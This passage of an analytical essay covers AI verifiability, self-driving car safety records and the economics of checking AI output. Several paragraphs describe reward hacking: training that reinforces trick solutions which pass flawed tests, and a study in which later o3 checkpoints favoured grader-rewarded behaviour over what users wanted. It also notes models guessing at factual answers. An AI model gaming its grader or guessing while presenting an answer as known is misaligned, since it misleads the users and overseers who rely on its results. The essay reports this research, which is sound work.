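Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved them so far. But he also says that a benchmark that was hard to verify would have difficulty becoming popular, which weakens his evidence. If researchers mostly build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to verify, we can't use results on them to judge whether AI learns other tasks more slowly. Narayanan found the same kind of selection effect behind Moravec's paradox.

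The law is also partly circular if people decide how verifiable a task is after AI has succeeded at it. Research mathematics now looks like an ideal case, but a few years ago someone could reasonably have called it hard to verify, because experts took months to check a long proof and translating one into Lean took even longer. Claude's 11-day translation of Wiles's proof into Lean changed that. AI became good at mathematics partly because computers could check proofs, and its skill at writing proofs has since greatly increased the number they can check.

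Predictions made beforehand are a fairer test. Karpathy named mathematics and code as fast-moving fields in November 2025, before the results of 2026. People had also named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, as the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. This makes it harder to argue that AI had solved only those famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

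That claim is too strong if it means that a model needs only a test. A thief can see instantly on a login page whether a guessed password is right, but a thousand wrong guesses at a random password give no hint about the next one. Practice helps only if attempts that score well have something in common that the model can learn. Wei's law allows for this because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. The same wording makes the law hard to disprove, because its defenders can say that any task AI has not yet solved is impossible or will take a little longer.

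Rapid progress in mathematics and code also doesn't show whether Wei's explanation or Erdil's evolutionary one is better, because both predict it, and companies had commercial reasons to favour code as well. Cases where the two disagree are more useful. Models still miscount objects in pictures, although a program can easily check the count, which favours Erdil. The failures of simulated household robots are also a problem for Wei's law, since a computer can score their attempts too. Judging research is a recent and abstract skill with no good check, so Erdil's theory suggests it should be easy for machines and Wei's law suggests it should be hard, and the TASTE results favour Wei.

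The best evidence for Wei's claim may come from within mathematics. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal checkers accepted, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. The blog suggested that AI could therefore produce a paper for a top journal, but several people replied that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write one. Proving a theorem and explaining the proof involve the same subject, often the same model and much of the same training text. A computer can check the proof but not whether the explanation is clear, and the explanations lag behind. The comparison is imperfect, because a proof millions of lines long would be hard for anyone to explain.

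### Skills that spread and graders that judge

Training on tasks with an automatic check can also improve a model at tasks without one, so automatic checking doesn't fully explain the order in which abilities arrive. The olympiad solutions of 2025 were written in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean can't check, and they still satisfied human markers. A model that has practised on problems with known answers may learn to detect its own mistakes or to try another approach when it gets stuck, and these habits are useful in a written proof too. It is much less clear how far they help with a legal brief or a business plan.

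Developers can also extend automatic scoring to more kinds of tasks. One way is to have experts write a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain, and have another model check the answer against each item. For a medical question, an item might be whether the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. This replaces one difficult judgment with several easier ones. It works best when experts can say in advance what a good answer includes, but for original research they often can't.

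Another way to check an answer is to have a model judge the whole of it, but it is hard to make a poor judge more accurate by asking it many times. If 101 judges were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so using 101 of them improves accuracy much less. Training can also exploit these shared mistakes, because if one copy wrongly accepts an answer, the others probably will too.

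A verifier that is accurate enough for easy problems may be useless for hard ones, because the wrong solutions it accepts can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the tests accept 1% of its incorrect programs. Out of 10,000 attempts, 10 correct programs and about 100 incorrect ones will pass. More than 90% of the solutions that training reinforces will then be wrong, and if many of them pass by the same trick, the model will learn that trick.

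Training may also give a model a more general tendency to do whatever its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. The later versions chose the grader's behavior more often. The study covered a single run of an older model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But it suggests that a rising score can partly reflect a growing tendency to do what the grader rewards.

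Proof checkers are less exposed to this problem because they should never accept a false proof. The people who checked the Riemann proof still guarded against cheating by running the checkers on an exported copy, which hidden code in the original files could not affect. No equivalent precaution exists for a research proposal or an essay, because the only score is the grader's opinion.

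## Rare failures and the slow arrival of self-driving cars

A good demonstration is much weaker evidence in driving than in mathematics, because nobody can discard a car's failed attempts the way a proof checker discards a model's failed proofs.

A self-driving car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-mile demonstration without one, and a passenger on a ten-mile ride will probably be impressed. But a fleet of such cars driving 4 million miles a week would average 4,000 dangerous mistakes a week. To reduce that to one, engineers would have to make the cars 4,000 times more reliable, and a passenger on a ten-mile ride would hardly notice the improvement.

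### From desert races to city taxis

In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The course was about 140 miles long, and the best entrant, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after little more than seven. Nineteen months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's came first. A third contest, in November 2007, was held on the streets of a disused air force base, where the cars had to follow California's traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six teams finished, but the streets had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the organisers could stop any car that went wrong.

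Google hired several of the leading contestants and started its own project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Forecasts soon became too optimistic. In September 2012, as California legalised testing, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that "you can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could use the technology. Ford announced on 16 August 2016 that it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in commercial service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. At a Tesla event on 22 April 2019, Elon Musk said, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year."

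These people all had cars, rides or shares to sell. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, was more careful in a talk in March 2016. He said that some people thought the technology was three years away and others thought thirty, and that "it's a bit of both." He expected self-driving cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads.

Urmson was right. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. By October 2026 the service covered 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). In California alone, Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026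 (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Forecasts of "about 2020" were therefore roughly right for part of one sunny city, but badly wrong about how quickly the service would spread.

### Why proof takes 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far a self-driving car would have to travel to prove that it was safe. Americans then died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car has a probability *F* of causing a death in any given mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, testers need a run so long that a car with that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

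(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*), or about 3/*F*.

Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 cars drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

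The calculation also assumes that nobody dies, which is the most favourable case. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take more than 11 billion miles. As the cars improve, deaths become rarer and their rate takes longer to measure.

A test fleet could not have driven 275 million miles before launch, but a commercial fleet can do so quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a total of 170.7 million driverless miles for Waymo at the end of 2025, and Waymo reported 271.3 million six months later. At that pace, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. The best evidence of safety therefore becomes available only after the public has started using the cars. For this reason, Kalra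 and Paddock recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

The software also keeps changing during those months. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which gives a larger sample but assumes that the record of older versions is a fair guide to the current one.

### Getting by with fewer miles

Developers can shorten the test by counting more common events. Police-reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles and reported crashes 190 times, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. Because real cars do crash, Kalra and Paddock also estimate the distance needed to show a 20% lower injury rate, which is 161 million miles, though a larger improvement would take far fewer miles to detect.

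We can draw conclusions about deaths from these counts only if a machine's minor crashes turn fatal about as often as a person's do. If a car caused 80% fewer injuries but each was five times as likely to be fatal, it would kill just as many people. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports on automated cars with a national sample of human crashes and found that the two differ. The automated cars' crashes much less often involved turning across another vehicle's path or hitting something with no other vehicle involved. This may well make deaths rarer still, but data on minor crashes alone can't establish that.

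Simulation can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. *TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulator, ran about 6,000 tests of Autoware Universe, a free self-driving program, and estimated that it crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Such tests are useful for ruling out unsafe programs. But the simulator gave the program the exact position of every vehicle and the colour of every traffic light, so the tests could not reveal errors in detecting them. The accuracy of any simulated crash rate also depends on whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

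Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not make the mistakes that cause fatal crashes now. But the test could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the records contained no such crashes.

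Another approach uses Bayesian reasoning to combine several kinds of evidence, starting with a probability based on earlier evidence and updating it as new observations arrive. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) recounts that *Driving to Safety* prompted proposals of this kind. Suppose simulations and engineering reviews make it 90% likely that a car has half the human death rate and 10% likely that it has twice that rate. About 46 million miles without a death would then raise the 90% to 95%. This greatly reduces the test miles needed, but the result depends entirely on whether the initial 90% was justified.

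### Situations that seldom occur

Achieving reliability and proving it are separate problems, and rare events make both hard. Suppose there were 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and each kind arose once in 10 million miles. A car would then meet something odd every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for a typical American driver. Yet a fleet that had driven 1.3 million miles, Google's total by 2015, would have met only about 12% of the kinds. Fixing one kind completely would remove only a thousandth of the problem.

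People can cope with an unfamiliar mattress in the road because they know what mattresses are. The driving programs of the 2010s contained little such knowledge, so their developers had to collect or invent examples. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter each of the 1,000 kinds about once every two and a half weeks. This gives a company with cars already on the road an advantage over newcomers.

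Even so, new failures keep appearing. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Construction sites on roads are common, but workers lay them out differently each time.

Errors can also build on one another during a trip. Recordings of human driving mostly show cars in the middle of their lane, so a program trained to copy that driving learns little about how to steer from anywhere else. A small steering error then puts the car in a position less common in the recordings, where the next error is likely to be bigger. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem at Carnegie Mellon around 1990 and addressed it by shifting the camera images sideways, so the network could also learn how to return to the middle.

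The most serious example involved Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, which is usually the safe response to a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

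### What the last failures cost

A self-driving taxi saves no wages until it can operate without a driver in the car. Suppose a driver costs $30 an hour. A car that handles 99.9% of its miles still needs that driver, so the company pays the full $30. Once the car is reliable enough for one remote worker on the same wage to look after 20 cars, the cost drops to $1.50 an hour per car. Almost all of the savings therefore come at the end of development, after years in which the car improves steadily but earns very little. By contrast, companies could sell chatbots that were often wrong because users could check the answers.

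Carmakers found they could sell unfinished automation by making the customer supervise it. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise can do much of the driving, but a person has to stay ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that the monotony of supervising wears down people's attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

Removing the driver also adds costs. Waymo's cars contact a remote worker when they need more information about a confusing situation. This lets the company run a service without solving every odd situation in advance, but the car must detect when it needs help and handle anything urgent by itself. The cars also drive only on roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so each new city requires preparation. The price of sensors was once a serious obstacle too. In January 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik,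 said the company had cut the price of its main laser sensor by 90%, from about $75,000 a few years earlier.

Hubbard found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, because they are travelling to their next customer or to a depot, so each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two. Growth is also expensive. Waymo had just borrowed $5 billion in October 2026. It had about 4,000 cars then and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

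### The safety record

The main comparisons with human drivers come from Waymo itself and from IIHS. Waymo compares its cars with all human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that companies had filed between 2021 and 2024, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

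| Source and type of crash | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, reportable to police | about 50 | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Waymo, any injury | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo, any airbag deployed | 271.3 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

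The crash counts in the Waymo rows are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that the company publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate, so they are slightly too narrow. Even so, the reductions are too large to be explained by chance, so if they aren't real, the comparison must be flawed.

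One possible flaw in the comparison is that people fail to report many crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this, but it uses a national estimate that may not fit its cities. It doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Another possible flaw is that the human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, therefore also compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Waymo's cars led to 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the recent models.

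Empty cars complicate the comparison because they have fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes he compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when he counted only occupied cars, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They can't account for most of Waymo's advantage, though, because its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injuries did.

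The IIHS study is independent of Waymo but relies on the company's mileage and crash reports, since no other operator publishes its miles. Its results vary by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. For injuries, it found an overall reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

These comparisons leave out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's figures cover only surface streets and exclude crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police records also omit untouched cars, so this second exclusion is fair, but it would hide any tendency of Waymo's cars to drive in ways that make other people crash.

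*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is still right about deaths. Waymo's cars have driven close to 275 million miles, but the company itself considers this too few to compare death rates in the places where it operates. Counting deaths also requires judgment. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). A rule that ignores blame would count his death against the Waymo, and it would have to count similar deaths against human drivers too.

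### Regulation, money and public opinion

Regulation explains why some cities got driverless taxis before others, but not why the forecasts for 2020 failed. Arizona welcomed test cars from 2015 and explicitly allowed cars with no one at the wheel in 2018. If permission had been the main obstacle, several companies should have been running large driverless services there by 2020, but only Waymo opened a driverless service to the public, and it was small.

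Liability makes each failure more expensive, because a company that removes the driver can no longer blame a driver for a crash. This gave companies good reason to keep human drivers longer. But the effect of liability depends on how often the cars crash, so it mostly added to the technical problem. The low claim rates in the Swiss Re study suggest liability should now be a smaller obstacle for Waymo than for a newcomer without a safety record.

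The Cruise accident did great damage, partly because of how the company behaved afterwards. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. This removed Waymo's main American competitor and may have slowed the spread of robotaxis after 2023. The accident did not stop the industry, since Waymo kept its permits in the same city under the same regulators and went on expanding. It also happened too late to explain any missed forecast for 2020 or 2021.

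Investment followed a similar pattern. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022, and Ford's chief executive said that profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off. The lack of money after that probably delayed some companies by years. But investors had been generous while companies were failing to keep their early promises, and they became cautious largely because the cars were late.

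The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting more than 36,000 road deaths a year from human driving. A stricter standard for machines is partly reasonable, because one software fault can affect thousands of cars at once and passengers can't judge the software. But the stricter standard does harm if it keeps safer cars off the road.

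Holding self-driving cars to a higher safety standard than human drivers can delay a car only if it already meets the human standard, and there is little sign that any company had such a car in 2016. Google's cars still had trained operators, and they had driven 1.3 million miles, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. The case that the double standard caused delay is stronger for the years after 2020. A 2024 study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, yet most of the fleet's growth came later. Public caution probably explains some of that wait, along with the time it took to build cars, map cities and raise money.

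## What it costs to run a capability and check its work

A capability can be possible for years before it is cheap enough to use. Self-driving cars could drive on ordinary streets long before they saved anyone a driver's wages. Language models show a similar delay, partly because their developers can improve accuracy by using more computation, which makes the first successes very expensive.

### Paying for more attempts

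A model can use more computation on a question by reasoning for longer, writing pages of intermediate steps that the user pays for. It can also try the question many times and submit one of the answers.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of puzzle on 10% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is about 52% for 7 attempts, 90% for 22 and 99% for 44. Going from 22 attempts to 44 doubles the cost and raises the chance of success by nine percentage points. If no program can recognise a correct solution, the developer can submit the most frequent answer instead. This works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and extra attempts won't help when it isn't.

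Models rarely succeed at tasks at the edge of their ability, so getting a first success means paying for many failures. If each attempt costs $1, checking is free and 1% of attempts succeed, a solution costs $100 on average. A later model that succeeds half the time at the same price per attempt brings this down to $2, even though the price of computation hasn't changed.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

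The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI's general language models rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024.

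In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published results for two settings on the same 100 puzzles in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The foundation had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so o3 at the cheaper setting cost five times as much as a person, and at the more expensive setting about 900 times as much. The extra attempts added roughly $453,000 to the bill and solved 12 more puzzles, at about $38,000 each. On a larger public set, o3 still failed about 9% of the puzzles after 1,024 attempts, although people find them straightforward.

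These dollar figures are rough estimates. OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that the foundation tested, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains, so the foundation multiplied the number of tokens by another model's price. Its estimate for the expensive setting began at around $3,000 a puzzle. By April 2025 it was possibly $30,000, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported, and it fell to $4,560 after a later change of reference model. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. A large combination of low-compute programs from the foundation's contest was cheaper and could already score 81% on a private set, though those programs were built for this one kind of puzzle, whereas o3 was a general model.

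Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for 49 cents a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). For roughly the same score, o3 had cost about 53 times as much if its price was $26 a puzzle, or about 400 times as much if it was $200, an earlier estimate that the *Addendum* uses.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, followed the same pattern. The winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a limit of $50 of computation per contest entry for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. If that limit also applied to the final, accuracy almost quadrupled on a similar budget. However, running costs are a small part of the expense. They exclude the work of the 8,466 teams that submitted more than 98,000 entries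 across ARC Prize's two contests in 2026.

### When more reasoning costs less

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort. It also compares two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the game. With the standard harness, the model keeps from one move to the next only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning.

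| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With o3, better scores had cost far more. Here, the maximum setting was the cheapest with either harness, probably because a model that reasons carefully about a game wastes fewer moves. The choice of harness affected cost even more. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to reconstruct it, which adds an expense unrelated to how hard the games are.

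The test set has 55 games, so the best score cost about $340 a game. People received $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they completed. That is about $18 per completed game if they completed them all, or about $31 if they completed half. GPT-6 Astra was better than most people at these games but cost at least ten times as much. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with the more generous harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

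### How unevenly prices fall

Prices may have fallen faster on ARC-AGI than on ordinary tasks, because it is a famous test that developers have worked hard on. In March 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching fixed scores fell on six benchmarks, and found declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines had begun only recently, so it was unclear whether they would last.

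More recent models show the same unevenness within a single release. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the smaller of two models that OpenAI released in November, matched GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of abilities for about 15% of the cost per task, mostly because its tokens cost a fifth as much. But on an index of coding tasks, Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it more often left important facts out of its answers. GPT-6.2 Astra only matched GPT-6 Astra at coding, though its tokens cost 20% less.

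Prices also reflect business decisions. A company can sell below cost to win customers, or keep its prices up while its own costs fall, so these figures are a more reliable guide to what users pay than to what the computation costs. They also leave out the user's work after the answer arrives, such as finding out which answers are guesses. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses at a factual question when it doesn't know the answer. At maximum effort, the rates were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for Sol.

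### The cost of an accepted result

Without the cost of development, the formula for an acceptable result becomes

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check)/success rate.

Let *n* be the average number of attempts a user needs to get one success when each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The user always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the user has to start over, so *n* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*n*, which gives *n* = 1/*p*.

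If an attempt costs $3, an expert check costs $100 and half of attempts succeed, each accepted result costs an average of (3 + 100)/0.5, or $206. Halving the price of the attempt lowers this to $203, while halving the price of the check lowers it to $106. Even a free model would save only $6. At the original prices, an expert who can do the whole job for $200 is cheaper, even though the model's attempt costs only $3.

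Raising the success rate to 100% would halve the cost to $103, but reliability takes time to improve. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) discusses estimates by the evaluation group METR of a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability, on tasks mostly drawn from software. At 80% it was only about 15 minutes, and a rough extrapolation to 99% gave less than a minute. Horizons were then doubling every seven months. At that pace, once models could complete hour-long tasks half the time, they would need another 14 months to reach 80% and almost four years to reach 99%. METR considered estimates at such high reliability untrustworthy, so the four-year figure is only a rough guide.

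How much this delay matters can depend on the time and money needed to check the work. A programmer with good automatic tests can use a model that fails half the time, because discarding a failure takes almost no effort. A user whose work is slow or expensive to check may have to wait years for a more reliable model.

Even a cheap, reliable model needs information about what the user wants. Ho gives the example of email. Models write a plausible message in seconds, but many of the emails he received depended on earlier conversations or on the sender's own preferences. Giving a model all of that information might mean recording people's conversations, which would intrude on their privacy. The formula leaves out this preparation, which can take longer than doing a short task by hand.

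### Physics calculations for $3

For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), experts supplied 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while specialists in neighbouring fields would take much longer. GPT-6 Astra, which could use the web and write and run programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3.

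One problem required finding a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, adapting its equations to four dimensions and solving them numerically. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. The project's organisers call such work "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to a new case. It is a large part of what physicists do, but it comes late in a project. The $3 doesn't cover the earlier work of choosing a question worth asking and turning it into a definite calculation.

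It doesn't include the cost of checking either. The contributors already knew the answers, and the organisers had converted them to numbers, so a program could do the marking. A physicist with a new problem has no answer key, so an expert has to check the result. If the expert charges $100 an hour and can check the calculation in one hour, an accepted result costs about $105 at a 98% success rate. If the expert can only check it by redoing it, which takes eight hours, the result costs about $819, slightly more than the $800 it would cost to have the expert do it alone.

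Answer keys also take a lot of work to make. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they adjusted the marking to allow for the different choices. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 20 data auditors for a project in which experts re-graded the models' physics answers. It concludes that existing evaluations were broken and that leading models had little room left to improve on the main benchmarks.

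A physicist may reasonably skip checking the answers of a model that is right 98% of the time. Such a model makes one error in 50 answers, so a $100 check that catches every error is worth buying only if a wrong answer would do more than $5,000 of damage. For a model that is right half the time, the threshold is $200. But if the 98% figure comes from a test with one failure in 50 problems, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in ten, which would lower the threshold from $5,000 to $1,000.

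### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

GitHub, which hosts software projects, used its AI programming assistant, Copilot, to rewrite the program that runs Copilot's agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

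In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) questions headlines that credited the project to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, or about 15 cents a line. At $100 an hour, one engineer's full-time work for 14.5 weeks would add $58,000. Reviewing every line at 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,000 hours and added another $200,000. GitHub may have spent much less on review, but even a modest amount of human work makes the true cost a good deal higher than the headline figure.

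A rewrite is also unusually easy to check. The old program already did the job, so the engineers could run both versions and compare their behaviour. A new product has no earlier version to compare against, so people first have to decide what it should do. GitHub sells Copilot, so it also had a commercial interest in publicising the result.

### A cheaper model that fails more often

The price of checking also affects which model is the better buy. Suppose a cheap model has a 65% chance of completing one of a company's coding tasks on any one attempt, at $1 an attempt, while a stronger model has an 85% chance at $10 an attempt.

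| Cost of a check | Accepted result from the cheap model | Accepted result from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.54 | $11.76 |
| $28 | about $45 | about $45 |
| $100 | $155 | $129 |

The cheaper model costs much less overall when a program checks the work, but more when an expert does. The two models cost the same overall when a check costs about 2.8 times as much as an attempt with the stronger model.

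A pass rate is an average across many tasks, however, and the chance of success can differ from task to task. The cheap model may pass some tasks every time and never pass others, in which case retrying wastes money. A sensible user would give each task to the cheap model first and send the failures to the stronger one. With free tests, this costs $4.50 a task, against $10 for the stronger model alone, and should solve at least as many tasks. If each check costs $100, it costs $139.50 a task, against $110 for the stronger model alone, because many tasks need two checks. The comparison also leaves out the staff and equipment a company would need to run the cheap model on its own machines.

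### When checking costs more than doing

For both the physics calculations and GitHub's rewrite, computation cost little compared with plausible costs for human work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built a theory of the whole economy around this imbalance in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computation gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the work falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time, experience and how long people must wait to see the results. A gap therefore opens between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

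Suppose an attempt costs $100 today and halves in price every year, a check always costs $80, and every attempt succeeds. A checked result costs $180 now, $130 next year and $105 the year after, and it can never cost less than $80. A firm that values the result at $150 can therefore make a profit with the check included from next year. A firm that values it at $70 never can, but from next year it can make a profit by skipping the check.

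Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect firms to deploy unchecked agents there because firms keep the savings while others bear some of the damage. Research proposals probably belong in this group, since a model can write hundreds in an afternoon but experts struggle to judge them. Formal proofs are cheap both to produce and to check. Folding laundry is hard to automate with robots but easy to verify, since anyone can see whether a shirt is folded. The remaining category is work that is hard both to automate and to verify.

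The theory could also explain why people first adopted AI products for chat, images and short pieces of code, since users can judge the results in seconds. But text, images and code were also the kinds of data that developers could collect most cheaply, so we can't tell from early adoption how much the ease of checking contributed.

The theory's most doubtful assumption is that human limits will keep verification expensive. In mathematics, proof checkers have already removed most of that expense. The paper partly allows for this by recommending heavy investment in better ways to verify. It also warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the models share blind spots. That warning is reasonable for a language model that grades essays, but a proof checker is an ordinary program that doesn't share those blind spots.

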